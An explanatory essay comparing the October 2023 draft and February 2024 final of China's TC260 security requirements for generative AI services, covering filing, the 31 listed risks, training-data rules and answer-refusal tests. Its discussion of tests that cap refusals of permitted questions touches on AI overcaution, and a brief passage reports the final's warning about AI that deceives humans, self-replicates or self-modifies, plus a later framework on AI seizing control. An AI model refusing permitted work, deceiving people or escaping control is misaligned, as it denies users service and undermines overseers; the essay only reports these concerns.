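# China's security requirements for generative AI services: the October 2023 draft and the February 2024 final compared

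## What the requirements are, who wrote them and how they are used

The Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求) is a Chinese technical document for providers, the organisations or people who offer a chatbot, image generator or similar service to the public in mainland China. It covers the data a provider feeds into a model, the model's answers, and the provider's duties to its users. It also sets the tests a provider runs on its own service before registering it with the authorities, a step called filing (备案).

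TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a draft of the requirements for comment on 11 October 2023 (the October draft) and a final version, TC260-003, dated 29 February 2024 (the February final). A reworked version has been in force as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, since 1 November 2025. The October draft and the February final have the same test scores and, almost word for word, the same list of risks, but they differ in the individual duties. The February final relaxed some absolute duties into duties to make an effort, dropped others and added a few.

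### The committee and the weight of its documents

The China Media Project (2024), a research group on Chinese media, describes TC260's job as working out the details that let people in industry follow cybersecurity policy set at the top. In this case, the policy came from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies.

Chinese rules for companies vary in how binding they are. Laws, and the measures that ministries issue under them, carry penalties. National standards with the prefix GB are also mandatory under the Standardization Law. Those with the prefix GB/T are only recommended, and the state encourages companies to use them. TC260-003 ranks lower still, because TC260 issued it in its own name. Two state bodies, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, issue national standards,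 while TC260 only proposes and administers them, as the opening pages of the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) show.

TC260 could publish the requirements sooner as a technical document, which ranks below a standard. Work on a standard has to begin with an open call for organisations that want to help draft it, but a technical document can skip that stage. According to SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements* (2024), an article from a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, TC260 chose the quicker form because companies urgently needed to know how to comply with rules already in force. When it released the document, the committee called for drafters to turn it into a full standard.

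In practice, providers still need to follow the document. Geopolitechs, in *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a newsletter article on the February final, says that it has no legal force but places it among the texts that regulators favour and companies widely follow. At the time, it was also the only official document with any detail on how to assess a generative AI service. Both versions contain a clause offering the text to the authorities as a reference for judging services. A provider that ignores it breaks no law, but the file it submits will fall short of the standard the regulator uses.

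### From the Interim Measures to a filing number

The requirements get their legal force from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Measures apply to services offered to the mainland public and exempt companies, universities and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 17 requires any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, where they cover the violation. Otherwise, regulators can issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct or, at most, suspend the service.

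Article 17 contains no method for the assessment. In *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a law-firm note from the month the Interim Measures took effect, the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) had to explain the duty from older rules and what they called limited practical experience. TC260's document later supplied a method.

Under the February final, a provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The assessor marks every clause of the four substantive chapters as conforming, not conforming or not applicable, with evidence or reasons. If the service does not meet a clause, the provider may show that a different measure achieves the same effect. Unlike the October draft, the final also lets the provider describe the steps it has taken so far and its plan for meeting the clause later. It adds an overall verdict that the requirements are fully met, partly met or not met at all, which disregards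 clauses that are only recommendations. Three people sign a self-assessment: the organisation's legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment as a whole, and the person responsible for its legal part.

The assessor samples the training data and model outputs and calculates a qualified rate for each, which is the share of samples that show none of 31 listed risks. The rate for model outputs must be at least 90%. However, neither version bars a provider from filing with a "partly met" verdict, and the authorities decide whether to accept the filing.

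The filing system predates generative AI chatbots. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces it to the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms and the later rules on "deep synthesis" (synthetic media such as deepfakes), which together created and amended an algorithm registry. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers and describes the original registration as largely a formality, which a company could complete up to ten working days after launch. The authorities added a second, much more demanding procedure alongside it for public generative AI services.

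An undated guide, the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the heavier procedure step by step:

1. The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office and receives the filing form.
2. It prepares its material according to the form and the assessment points.
3. It assesses its service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
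5. The provincial office reviews the papers and tests the model. If it finds fault, the company revises the papers or adjusts the model and tries again; if not, the file goes up to the national CAC.
6. The CAC repeats the review of the papers, adds a technical review of its own, and either issues a filing number or sends the company back to the start.

The filing package includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company must supply test accounts both with and without its extra content filters, so officials can see what the model produces without them. A company that only calls an already filed model through an API follows a simpler procedure and submits no assessment report.

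Scholars disagree on whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports lawyers' observation that many firms now only register their assessments with local CAC offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who holds that regulators withheld acceptance until a model's safety and security satisfied them. The lawyers' accounts favour Sheehan on what matters most to a provider, which is that officials test the model before launch and can keep it offline. No company formally fails, but one can spend a long time in repeated testing and retraining. The same lawyers contradicted one another on details, such as whether provincial offices run tests or just forward papers (in the Guangzhou guide, they run tests). By 30 June 2025 the CAC had registered 439 services, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

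The October draft required a provider to reassess its service and file again after an important model update. The February final kept the reassessment but dropped the requirement to file again, although Article 17 of the Interim Measures still requires providers to report changes to what they have filed.

### Two weeks of consultation and 35 drafters

The public had only two weeks to comment on the draft, from 11 to 25 October 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The comment period was longer for the draft national standard, which TC260 released in May 2024 and kept open for comment until 22 July, according to *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024). The final version of the requirements is dated 29 February 2024, and TC260 officially unveiled it on 4 March, according to SESEC.

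The October draft does not list its drafters. The final version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024, English translation), lists 35 drafting organisations in its preface. Ten are state institutes and laboratories, including the China Electronics Standardization Institute, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Eight are universities, including Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang. The other 17 are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Zhipu AI, Baichuan, SenseTime, iFlytek, Huawei Cloud, Ant Group, the chipmaker Enflame and the telecom operators China Mobile and China Unicom.

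Some of these companies had already been through the approval procedure. The South China Morning Post's report on the October draft mentioned that the government had already approved chatbots from Baidu, iFlytek, Zhipu AI and Baichuan, all of which are listed among the drafters of the final.

Foreign firms had a smaller part. SESEC found no European company among the principal drafters. Before the release, TC260 held several closed-door briefings where Chinese and foreign companies could question the main drafters. The drafters explained the draft on the spot but took no formal comments, which had to be sent by email. Participants said a few foreign companies objected, some strongly.

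### The 31 listed risks

Nearly every test in the document depends on Appendix A, a list of 31 risks in five groups. The groups follow the five paragraphs of Article 4 of the Interim Measures in order, often in the same words.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A.1 Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the image of the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
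| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, leaking trade secrets, using data or platforms for unfair competition |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to physical or mental health, misuse of a person's likeness, damage to reputation, breach of privacy |
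| A.5 Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, or content that is not grossly wrong but no help to the user, for instance in medical information or psychological counselling |

Only 27 of the 31 risks have a definite subject, because each of the first four groups ends in a catch-all, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations". The two risks in A.5 concern quality more than prohibited content. The February final makes this split explicit in a note that "illegal and unhealthy information" (违法不良信息), a category from earlier rules on online content, mainly refers to the 29 risks in A.1 to A.4.

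The list hardly changed between October and February. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) listed "ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination" in the first group and ethnic discrimination again in the second. The final version keeps ethnic hatred in the first group but drops ethnic discrimination from it, which removes the overlap.

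The 17 risks in A.1 and A.2 get the strictest treatment. The compulsory keyword list and the questions that a model must refuse to answer have to cover only these 17, which also need more test questions per risk than the rest. TC260 gives no reason. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the May 2024 draft of the national standard, which kept this arrangement, concludes that political censorship is the "bottom line". Part of the arrangement has a practical explanation, since a word list can catch a slogan or a slur but is of little use against a leaked trade secret. That does not explain why each risk in A.1 requires 200 keywords and each in A.2 only 100, and Bit Wise's reading fits that difference better.

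### "Security" or "safety"

The Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) can mean either "safety" or "security", so the document circulates under two English names. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated both versions, chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. The Chinese original, TC260's *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), has an English title on its cover that uses "security". Bit Wise follows the official title but notes that some of the risks fit "safety" better and others fit "security" better.

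Neither "security" nor "safety" fits well. "Security" can suggest protection from hackers, and "safety" can suggest keeping an AI system from doing unintended harm, but most entries in Appendix A concern content that the state forbids or that infringes somebody's legal rights. The committee chose "security" and uses it broadly enough to cover all of these.

### The official reasons, and the missing ones

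TC260 gives its rationale only in the opening chapters. According to the general provisions, the document supports the Interim Measures and sets the basic requirements that providers must follow. According to the scope clause, providers use it to assess and improve their services, and the authorities may consult it when they judge those services. Neither version gives a reason for any particular number, such as the 5% of illegal and unhealthy information above which a provider must give up a source of training data.

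The February final adds a passage to its general provisions on risks well beyond content control. Under it, providers should pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious with AI that may be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The later chapters include no test for these risks, and Appendix A does not list them. TC260 returned to the subject in September 2024, when it introduced an AI safety framework that considers the possibility of AI trying to seize control from humans, according to the China Media Project.

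TC260 appears to have published no explanation of the individual changes it made between October and February, so any account of its motives comes from outside analysts. The October draft barred providers from using unfiled foundation models (large general-purpose models that others can adapt) for research and development. The final version bars them only from offering services based on unfiled third-party models. Geopolitechs tentatively suggests that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act may have inspired the change, and that the remaining ban might reflect official dislike of start-ups that build on American models such as Llama 2.

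The first suggestion is hard to rule out, but the drafters could have drawn on a domestic source, since Article 2 of the Interim Measures already exempts research that never reaches the public. The Interim Measures may also be the source of the new duty to assess the supply chain of the computing systems, the addition that CSET singled out as notable. Article 6 encourages the use of secure and trustworthy "chips, software, tools, computational power", and the new clause lists the same four things in the same order.

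## Training data: choosing, filtering and labelling it

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers to train on data from lawful sources and to respect intellectual property, but it does not explain how to check either. In chapter 5 of both versions, TC260 set out a procedure that covers each step from choosing a source to having people label its contents. A later chapter contains two sampling tests for the finished dataset. The rules cover all data fed directly into the model, including both the large body of text or images used at the start and the small sets of examples used for fine-tuning (the later adjustment of a trained model).

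### Choosing sources

The October draft required providers to assess each data source and blacklist any in which more than 5% of the content was illegal and unhealthy information. Providers could not train on anything from a blacklisted source. The February final replaces the blacklist with two checks, one on each source before collection and one on the collected data afterwards. A provider may not collect from a source that exceeds the 5% limit at the first check, or train on data that exceed it at the second.

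Both versions use the same threshold, but the draft blacklisted sources that failed and had no clause for removing them. The final does not stop a provider from reassessing a website that failed a few months earlier. It does require the provider to check twice, which should catch a source that looked clean in the first sample. Neither version sets a sample size for these checks or defines a "source". The 2025 national standard later did both. The definition matters because a provider that counts a whole platform as one source can offset a bad forum with several good ones.

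The final also changes what counts towards the 5%. Both versions define illegal and unhealthy information by reference to 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types of content in a 2019 regulation. *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, Conventus Law's commentary on the October draft, reproduces the list, which includes exaggerated headlines, hyped gossip and improper comment on natural disasters. Read literally, the draft would have put many ordinary tabloid sites on the blacklist. Conventus Law warned that the boundaries were hard to draw and could make providers either too cautious or too relaxed. The note in the final eases this problem because it focuses on 29 of the 31 risks listed in Appendix A, which does not mention headlines or gossip. This note may matter more to a company that crawls the web than the loss of the blacklist, although the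 word "mainly" leaves the older definition in place.

Both versions require several sources for each language and each type of data. The draft also required every provider to combine domestic and foreign sources in a reasonable mix. The final requires this only "if it is necessary to use foreign corpora", so a wholly domestic dataset is acceptable. The clause concerns where data come from, although CSET's introduction to the draft said that providers had to include more foreign-language content. The Chinese term for "foreign", 境外, means outside the mainland's borders, including Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. An English text from a Beijing publisher is therefore domestic, and a Chinese-language newspaper from Taipei is foreign.

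Few large models could do without foreign data. *大模型训练数据白皮书* (Alibaba Research Institute, 2024), a white paper on training data from Alibaba's in-house think tank, reports that 59.8% of the world's websites are in English and 1.3% in Chinese. Alibaba trains its Qwen model mainly on these two languages. Neither version of the requirements gives a ratio for a "reasonable" mix of domestic and foreign data.

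Providers may not use any amount of content that the authorities block. The draft limited this ban to information blocked under cybersecurity laws and cited Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which lets officials order the blocking of prohibited material from abroad. The final version drops the citation and extends the ban to material blocked under regulations and "policy documents". Geopolitechs counted this among the stricter changes and called policies a more ambiguous concept than laws. The final version does not identify the policy documents, which makes them harder for providers to look up than laws.

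### Records for each kind of data

For every source, the provider needs papers that show where the data came from. The two versions sort data into the same four kinds.

| Kind of data | October draft | February final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open-source | A licence agreement or other authorisation for the source | The same |
| Self-collected (made in-house or taken from the internet) | Collection records; no collecting where others have expressly forbidden it, for instance through the robots protocol, which tells web crawlers what to leave alone | The same, with two more examples: other technical barriers, and personal information that the individual has refused to release |
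| Commercial | A valid contract; no use if the seller cannot document that the data are legal | A valid contract; no use if the seller cannot give commitments and evidence on source, quality and security; the provider must review all of it |
| Entered by users | Records of the user's authorisation | The same |

Both versions include a note on open datasets that are only lists of links. A provider that downloads the linked content must treat it as self-collected and cannot rely on the list's open licence alone.

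Only the rule on commercial data changed much. The draft required proof that the data was legal, which would have been difficult to provide honestly because a seller can hardly prove the legality of millions of items. The final version accepts a seller's commitments with supporting evidence but requires the provider to examine them, which leaves the provider less room to blame the seller.

The rule on self-collected data follows existing Chinese court practice. According to Conventus Law, no statute deals directly with web scraping, and judges ask whether the scraper broke "the principles of honesty and commercial ethics". Ignoring a site's robots file or using the scraped data excessively can count against the scraper. The commentary also reports that the writing service PenShen ZuoWen publicly accused its partner Xue Er Si of scraping its servers without consent to train a forthcoming AI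 model.

### Filtering, copyright and personal information

After collecting data from acceptable sources, a provider has to filter it with keywords, classification models (programs trained to recognise prohibited content) and manual spot checks. TC260's Chinese text of the final requires providers to thoroughly filter all (全部) of their data, but it does not require the filtering to catch every prohibited item. CSET's English translation, "thoroughly filter out all illegal and unhealthy information", applies "all" to the prohibited information instead. This sounds like a demand for perfectly clean data, which would be hard to reconcile with the later tests, since they allow some bad items.

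On intellectual property, both versions require a responsible person, a management strategy, a channel for complaints and a warning to users in the service agreement. They also recommend that providers publish a summary of the training data that involve intellectual property and answer outsiders' questions about them. The main change is to the search for infringements. In the draft, the responsible person had to identify infringements in the data, with attention to copyright in literary, artistic and scientific works, trade secrets in commercial and user-entered data, and compliance with trademark and patent law. In the final, the provider has to identify the "main" risks of infringement, and the only example given is copyright. It still may not train on data in which it finds a problem.

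That last duty could rule out a lot of training data. Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, write in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that training on copyrighted works without permission very likely infringes the right of reproduction. Lin (2025) is less definite in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, a study of the obstacles to producing and trading training data. Lin notes that the Copyright Law requires permission in advance, with 13 exceptions, and places AI training in a grey area with no clear exemption. Li Mingxuan (2025) argues in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用* that training should be treated as fair use because rights holders are so numerous, and the use of their data so hard to trace, that the market cannot supply the licences.

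A provider that searches a web-scale dataset thoroughly will find infringement, or at least a serious risk of it, almost everywhere. The final makes the intellectual property clause workable mostly by asking providers to search less thoroughly. The Interim Measures were relaxed in a similar way during 2023. According to Alibaba Research Institute, the April draft required training data to contain nothing that infringed intellectual property, while the July version only forbade providers to infringe other people's rights.

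The clause on personal information looks much stricter in the English translation of the final than it is. In the draft, a provider needed the individual's consent or another lawful ground. CSET's translation of the final has it obtain consent "and" comply with other circumstances laid down by law, which would make consent necessary in every case. The Chinese has 或者, "or":

> 应取得对应个人同意或者符合法律、行政法规规定的其他情形

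The same word appears in the clause on sensitive personal information, which calls for separate consent or another lawful ground, so the basic rule did not change. Allowing another lawful ground makes a large difference for web data, because a provider cannot ask everyone whose name appears on a public page, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows reasonable use of information that people have already made public.

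The final version dropped the draft's third clause, which required written consent or another lawful ground for using faces and other biometric information. Written consent is a demanding form, since a national standard that was about to take effect ruled out clicking a button to agree. Conventus Law pointed out that under Article 14 of the Personal Information Protection Law only laws and administrative regulations can require written consent, and that none did so for biometric data. This objection is the most likely reason for the deletion. The rule on separate consent still covers biometric data, because they are sensitive personal information under the same law.

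### Labelling

People then label part of the data, for instance by writing model answers or marking which of two answers is better. Both versions distinguish functional labelling, which teaches the model to do its tasks, from security labelling, which teaches it to avoid the 31 listed risks. Each type needs its own written rules, and the security rules must cover all 31 risks.

For functional labelling, the provider checks a sample of each batch by hand. It has the batch labelled again if it finds inaccurate content, and discards the batch if it finds illegal and unhealthy information. For security labelling, every item needs approval from at least one reviewer. Nobody may both label and review within the same task, and labellers must have enough time for each task.

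All of this was in the October draft. The final adds that the provider must organise security training for labellers, and that its examination must test whether they understand the rules, can use the tools, can recognise security risks and can manage data securely. It also recommends storing security labels separately. The Chinese text of the final keeps the draft's requirement to qualify labellers before they start work (给予合格者标注上岗资格), though CSET's English translation leaves it out.

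Neither version sets a quantity. A separate labelling standard, still a draft when Bit Wise described it in 2024, included accuracy thresholds and a minimum share of 30% for security labels.

### The two sampling tests

Before filing, the provider tests the training data as a whole, in two ways that did not change between October and February:

- People check at least 4,000 items, drawn at random from all the training data. At least 96% must be free of the 31 listed risks.
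- Keyword lists, classification models and similar tools check a random sample of at least 10% of all the data. At least 98% must be free of them.

The hand check allows up to 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000, or 4%. If the reviewers make no mistakes, a dataset with 3% bad items almost always passes, one with exactly 4% passes about half the time, and one with 5% passes about twice in a thousand attempts. The requirements don't define the size of an "item". It could be a sentence or an entire book, and a longer item is more likely to contain something prohibited.

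These tests are much stricter than the 5% rule for sources, as an example shows. Suppose a provider collects a million items from each of two websites. On the first site 3% of the items are bad, and on the second 5%. Both are acceptable, because the rule excludes only sources above 5%. Together they contain 80,000 bad items in two million, or 4%. That is exactly on the line for the hand check and twice what the tool check allows. To get down to 2%, the provider has to remove *x* bad items such that

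(80,000 − *x*) / (2,000,000 − *x*) = 0.02

which gives *x* ≈ 40,800, slightly more than half of them. Leaving out the second website would not be enough, since the first one alone, at 3%, also fails the tool check. The source rule keeps out the worst material, and the filter has to do the rest.

The example assumes that the bad items fall under the first four groups of Appendix A. The final's source rule mainly covers the 29 risks in those groups, whereas the sampling tests cover all 31, including inaccurate and unhelpful content in sensitive services. A forum full of wrong medical advice might contain hardly any illegal and unhealthy information and so pass as a source. If the provider is building a medical chatbot, the same posts count as bad items in the sampling tests.

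The required pass rate is 98% when tools check the data and 96% when people do, perhaps because TC260 expected the tools to miss things and considered the two figures roughly equivalent. Both versions describe classification models as tools for filtering the data and for assessing security, and neither requires a different model for each job. A provider that uses the same model for both is almost certain to get a good score, even with the higher threshold, because the model will miss whatever it missed the first time. The manual check of 4,000 items is more independent, but it covers only a tiny part of any large dataset.

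### Enforcement and the case for looser input rules

Several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on traceability and intellectual property are difficult to enforce in practice. This is plausible, because officials can question a model through its test accounts but depend largely on the provider's own report to check its training data. They can also spot an answer that insults the state more easily than an unlicensed novel among billions of documents. L-Squared, an anonymous tech worker in Beijing, told Bit Wise that companies may use non-compliant data and conceal it, but this is one person's opinion, with no documented case to support it. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, its translation of the 2025 text, raises a similar doubt about the stricter data rules there, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

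In its white paper of May 2024, the Alibaba Research Institute asks the government to replace restrictions on inputs with control of outputs and remedies after the fact. It objects in particular to having to obtain consent for personal information and to find and delete data that might infringe intellectual property, and it argues that a shortage of training data is already holding back Chinese models. An Alibaba article from the previous month, which Bit Wise quotes, set three limits to this openness: national security, personal information and trade secrets. Copyright is not among them, so Alibaba is in good part asking for freer use of other people's works. It has an obvious interest in that, and Alibaba Cloud was one of the drafters of the February final. Lin, writing in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, takes much the same position ("loose in, strict out") and would even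 allow some personal information in training data as long as the provider manages the data securely and the model's outputs are safe.

The white paper also suggests, on technical grounds, that keeping bad examples in the training data with a warning label can teach a model to recognise danger better than deleting them. Chinese industry analysts usually assume the opposite, that a model that never saw prohibited content will not produce it ("safe in, safe out").

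Experiments partly support both views. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times on about eight million pictures, each time with a different share of unsafe ones. They then gave each version 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them designed to provoke unsafe images.

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images in the output |
| --- | --- |
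| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced unsafe outputs without measurably lowering image quality. The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number, which favours percentage rules like TC260's. But most of the increase in unsafe outputs came before that share reached 5%. If Chinese chatbots behave at all like this image generator, a 5% limit does little alone and the 98% test is the more useful rule. The experiment also partly supports Alibaba's position. Even with every flagged image removed, one output in six was unsafe, so providers still need output controls. With harmless prompts, about 1% of images were unsafe whatever the training data.

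For language models, whether filtering helps seems to depend on what it is meant to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked the dangerous knowledge and resisted later attempts to restore it. Filtering worked less well against toxic language, and in two other studies the paper discusses, filtered models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones after safety training. One proposed explanation, similar to Alibaba's, is that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to refuse it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) still considers filtering before training the safer option while the safeguards developers add afterwards remain weak.

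Filtering should work best on the content in Appendix A that the authorities want a model not to know, such as a banned account of a political event. It is less certain to work on the nine kinds of discrimination the appendix also lists, because a model has to recognise an insult to avoid repeating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the harmfulness of a text depends on its context, which complicates any calculation of the percentage of "bad" data. A history of ethnic persecution and a pamphlet calling for it share much of their vocabulary, so a keyword filter may well remove both.

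## Models, services and tests: what providers must do

A model trained on well-filtered data can still give bad answers, so the later chapters of the requirements cover the model itself, the service around it and the tests a provider runs before filing. Between October and February, TC260 relaxed several duties in these chapters, added others that were mostly technical, and kept every pass mark the same. It also changed some of the figures from requirements to recommendations, which is easy to miss in English.

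### Building on someone else's model

TC260's October draft banned unfiled foundation models. Read literally, the ban also covered a company's own unfinished models, although a company files a model only when it is ready to launch. According to the South China Morning Post's *China proposes stricter curbs on training data and models*, developers would have to build their language models on foundation models that the authorities had licensed.

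The February final narrows the clause to services built on third-party models, which fits the exemption for non-public development in the Interim Measures. Duan, Cai and Jin, lawyers at Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that this exemption greatly lightened the compliance burden on model development and eased the worries of companies that use such tools internally. The October clause would have removed much of that relief through a document that ranks below the Measures. TC260 therefore had a good legal reason to narrow it, whatever its view of foreign models.

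The remaining ban mattered most to start-ups that had built on foreign open models such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and adapt. Geopolitechs read it as a ban on public services that use unregistered American models and expected it to hurt many Chinese start-ups if officials enforced it. The article compared the danger of relying on such models to China's earlier experience with semiconductors. Bit Wise reports that some Chinese lawyers read the ban less strictly. They thought a provider could not use an unfiled model directly in a service, but could still win approval if it fine-tuned the model enough and showed that the result complied.

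The wording favours the strict reading. Foundation models are by definition meant for adaptation, so a service that runs on a fine-tuned Llama is still based on one. The document also sets no amount of fine-tuning after which a model no longer counts as someone else's. But the assessment procedure gives the lawyers some support. A start-up could mark this one clause as not conforming, argue that its own training and tests achieve the same security, and file anyway, leaving the decision to officials.

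The Guangzhou guide has a simpler procedure for companies that call an already filed model. This gives start-ups a reason to choose a Chinese model even if the law would allow them to use Llama. TC260 left the clause out of the May 2024 draft.

### Lighter duties

The October draft required generated content to agree with scientific common sense and "mainstream perception" and to contain no errors, a standard no language model could have met. Under the final version, providers are to take technical measures that reduce errors and bring answers closer to common sense and mainstream views. The final version also softens the neighbouring clause on helpfulness in the same way. The new wording resembles the Interim Measures, which call for effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability.

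The final version uses the phrase "technical measures" mainly in its clauses on accuracy and helpfulness. The draft required answers to be correct and useful, whereas the final only requires providers to try to make them so, which is a lighter duty. Geopolitechs nevertheless counts the phrase among the stricter changes, as an extra burden on providers to prevent harmful output.

The rules on minors also shrank. For any service open to them, the draft required the provider to:

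- let guardians set password-protected controls against addiction;
- limit the number and length of a child's conversations each day, and ask for an administrator's password beyond that limit;
- obtain a guardian's confirmation before a child spent money;
- filter out unsuitable content and show content that is good for children.

The final keeps the guardian's controls and the duty to show beneficial content, but drops the password on those controls, the daily limit and the separate filter. It replaces the guardian's confirmation with a ban on selling minors services that exceed their capacity under civil law, which depends on age. Geopolitechs describes this ban as enhanced protection. The ban may stop some purchases that a careless guardian would have approved, but overall the final requires less of providers than the draft did. The Cyber Security Association of China's *网络安全技术 向未成年人提供生成式人工智能服务安全指引*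 (2025) later set out separate guidelines for services to minors, in force since 1 December 2025. Its drafters include Alibaba, Baidu, a youth research centre and the Beijing Internet Court.

Providers can also train their models on what users type. The draft required a provider to agree with each user on whether it could do this, and to offer a way to turn it off within four clicks of the main screen. The final version still requires an opt-out but no longer requires the agreement. It mentions the four-click option only as an example of a convenient way to opt out, along with voice commands.

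Geopolitechs describes the change as a move from prior agreement to an easy opt-out. That is correct for this clause, but the chapter on training data still requires a record of the user's authorisation, and neither clause mentions the other. A cautious provider would keep the authorisation in its user agreement, so the change may make little difference in practice.

Several other duties became lighter:

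- **Updates:** The duty to file again after an important update is gone, which leaves only the internal reassessment. Neither version explains which updates are important.
- **Marking AI-generated content:** The draft listed five methods, including visible notices, hidden watermarks and file metadata. The final only refers to national rules and standards.
- **Transparency:** Telling the public which foundation model a service uses is now a recommendation. On the other hand, providers must now tell users what personal information they collect and how they use it.

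### New duties

The final version adds a requirement that providers screen what users type and take measures, such as suspending the service, if someone enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in one day. The measures also apply to users who obviously try to make the model produce such material. In CSET's English translation, a single obvious attempt is enough to trigger them, but in TC260's Chinese text the count comes before both kinds of behaviour and more naturally applies to both.

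The clause sets no length for a suspension and leaves the details to the law and the user agreement. It also makes no exception for people with a good reason to enter prohibited text. A forum moderator who asks the model to classify abusive posts could reach the limit within minutes. Even so, providers may have welcomed the rule. In a white paper that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba attributed much of the content risk to malicious input from users and called controlling users one of the most effective remedies.

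Another new clause concerns the computers used for training and for inference (running the finished model). Providers must assess the supply chain of their chips, software, tools and computing power. The assessment focuses on whether the supply is continuous and stable, rather than on flaws or hidden access in the chips. American export controls already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a provider that relied on them had an obvious risk to report. The clause does not forbid foreign chips or define a passing result. It also recommends chips that verify their software when they start up.

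Most of the other additions are ordinary IT security. Providers must:

- separate the training environment from the inference environment, to prevent data leaks and improper access;
- monitor inputs for attacks, such as floods of requests meant to overload the service;
- regularly audit their code and development frameworks, especially open-source ones;
- keep backups of data, models and tools, with a plan for restoring them.

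The sentence on long-term risks, from self-replicating AI to biological weapons, is the most unusual addition. It uses the same Chinese word for "shall" as the document's other requirements. However, it is in chapter 4, and the assessor marks only the clauses in chapters 5 to 8, so a provider can complete the assessment without mentioning it.

A provider could include questions about nerve agents in its tests under terrorism, one of the 31 listed risks, but it does not have to. Self-replication fits nowhere on the list because the list covers content, not system behavior. Asking a model questions would also be a poor way to detect self-replication.

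### Three tests of the model's answers

Both versions require the same three tests, with the same pass marks.

| Test | Questions drawn at random | Pass mark | With the smallest sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are the answers clean? | At least 1,000, from a bank covering all 31 listed risks | At least 90% clean | At least 900 of 1,000 |
| Does the model refuse forbidden questions? | At least 300, from a bank covering the 17 risks in A.1 and A.2 | At least 95% refused | At least 285 of 300 |
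| Does the model answer permitted questions? | At least 300, from a bank covering 13 topics | At most 5% refused | At most 15 of 300 |

For the first test, the provider checks three sets of answers: one by hand, one with keyword lists and one with a classification model. At least 90% of the answers in each set have to pass. A note in chapter 6 defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing. The test clauses use the same term, so a provider apparently cannot pass by filtering a bad model's output.

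A model can average 90% and still have a serious weakness. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 for each of the eight risks in A.1, which include subversion and separatism. That makes 400, so a sample of 1,000 will contain about 200 of them. A model that answers half of these badly and everything else perfectly gives about 100 bad answers, which is right at the 10% limit. The second test is more likely to reveal this weakness because it covers only the risks in A.1 and A.2 and allows 15 failures in 300.

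Even then, a provider needs some margin above 95%. A model that refuses exactly 95% of forbidden questions in the long run will pass a test of 300 random questions only slightly more than half the time. At 97%, it will pass about 98% of the time. According to Bit Wise, NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, also recommends at least 97%, but because provincial regulators often demand higher scores than the written requirements do.

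A model could do very well in the first two tests by refusing every question, because a refusal contains no slander or pornography and would nearly always count as clean. The third test rules out this strategy. Its questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Many of these are subjects a cautious developer would want the model to avoid. Chapter 7 sets the same limit for the live service, where the provider must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to elicit prohibited content, and answer all others normally.

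In October 2023, the South China Morning Post found that some Chinese chatbots refused to say whether Taiwan is part of China and abruptly ended the conversation, while others briefly said yes before ending it. If a provider included this question among the permitted ones, a refusal would count against the model but the brief yes would not. Together, the tests therefore favor the officially acceptable answer over a refusal on such subjects.

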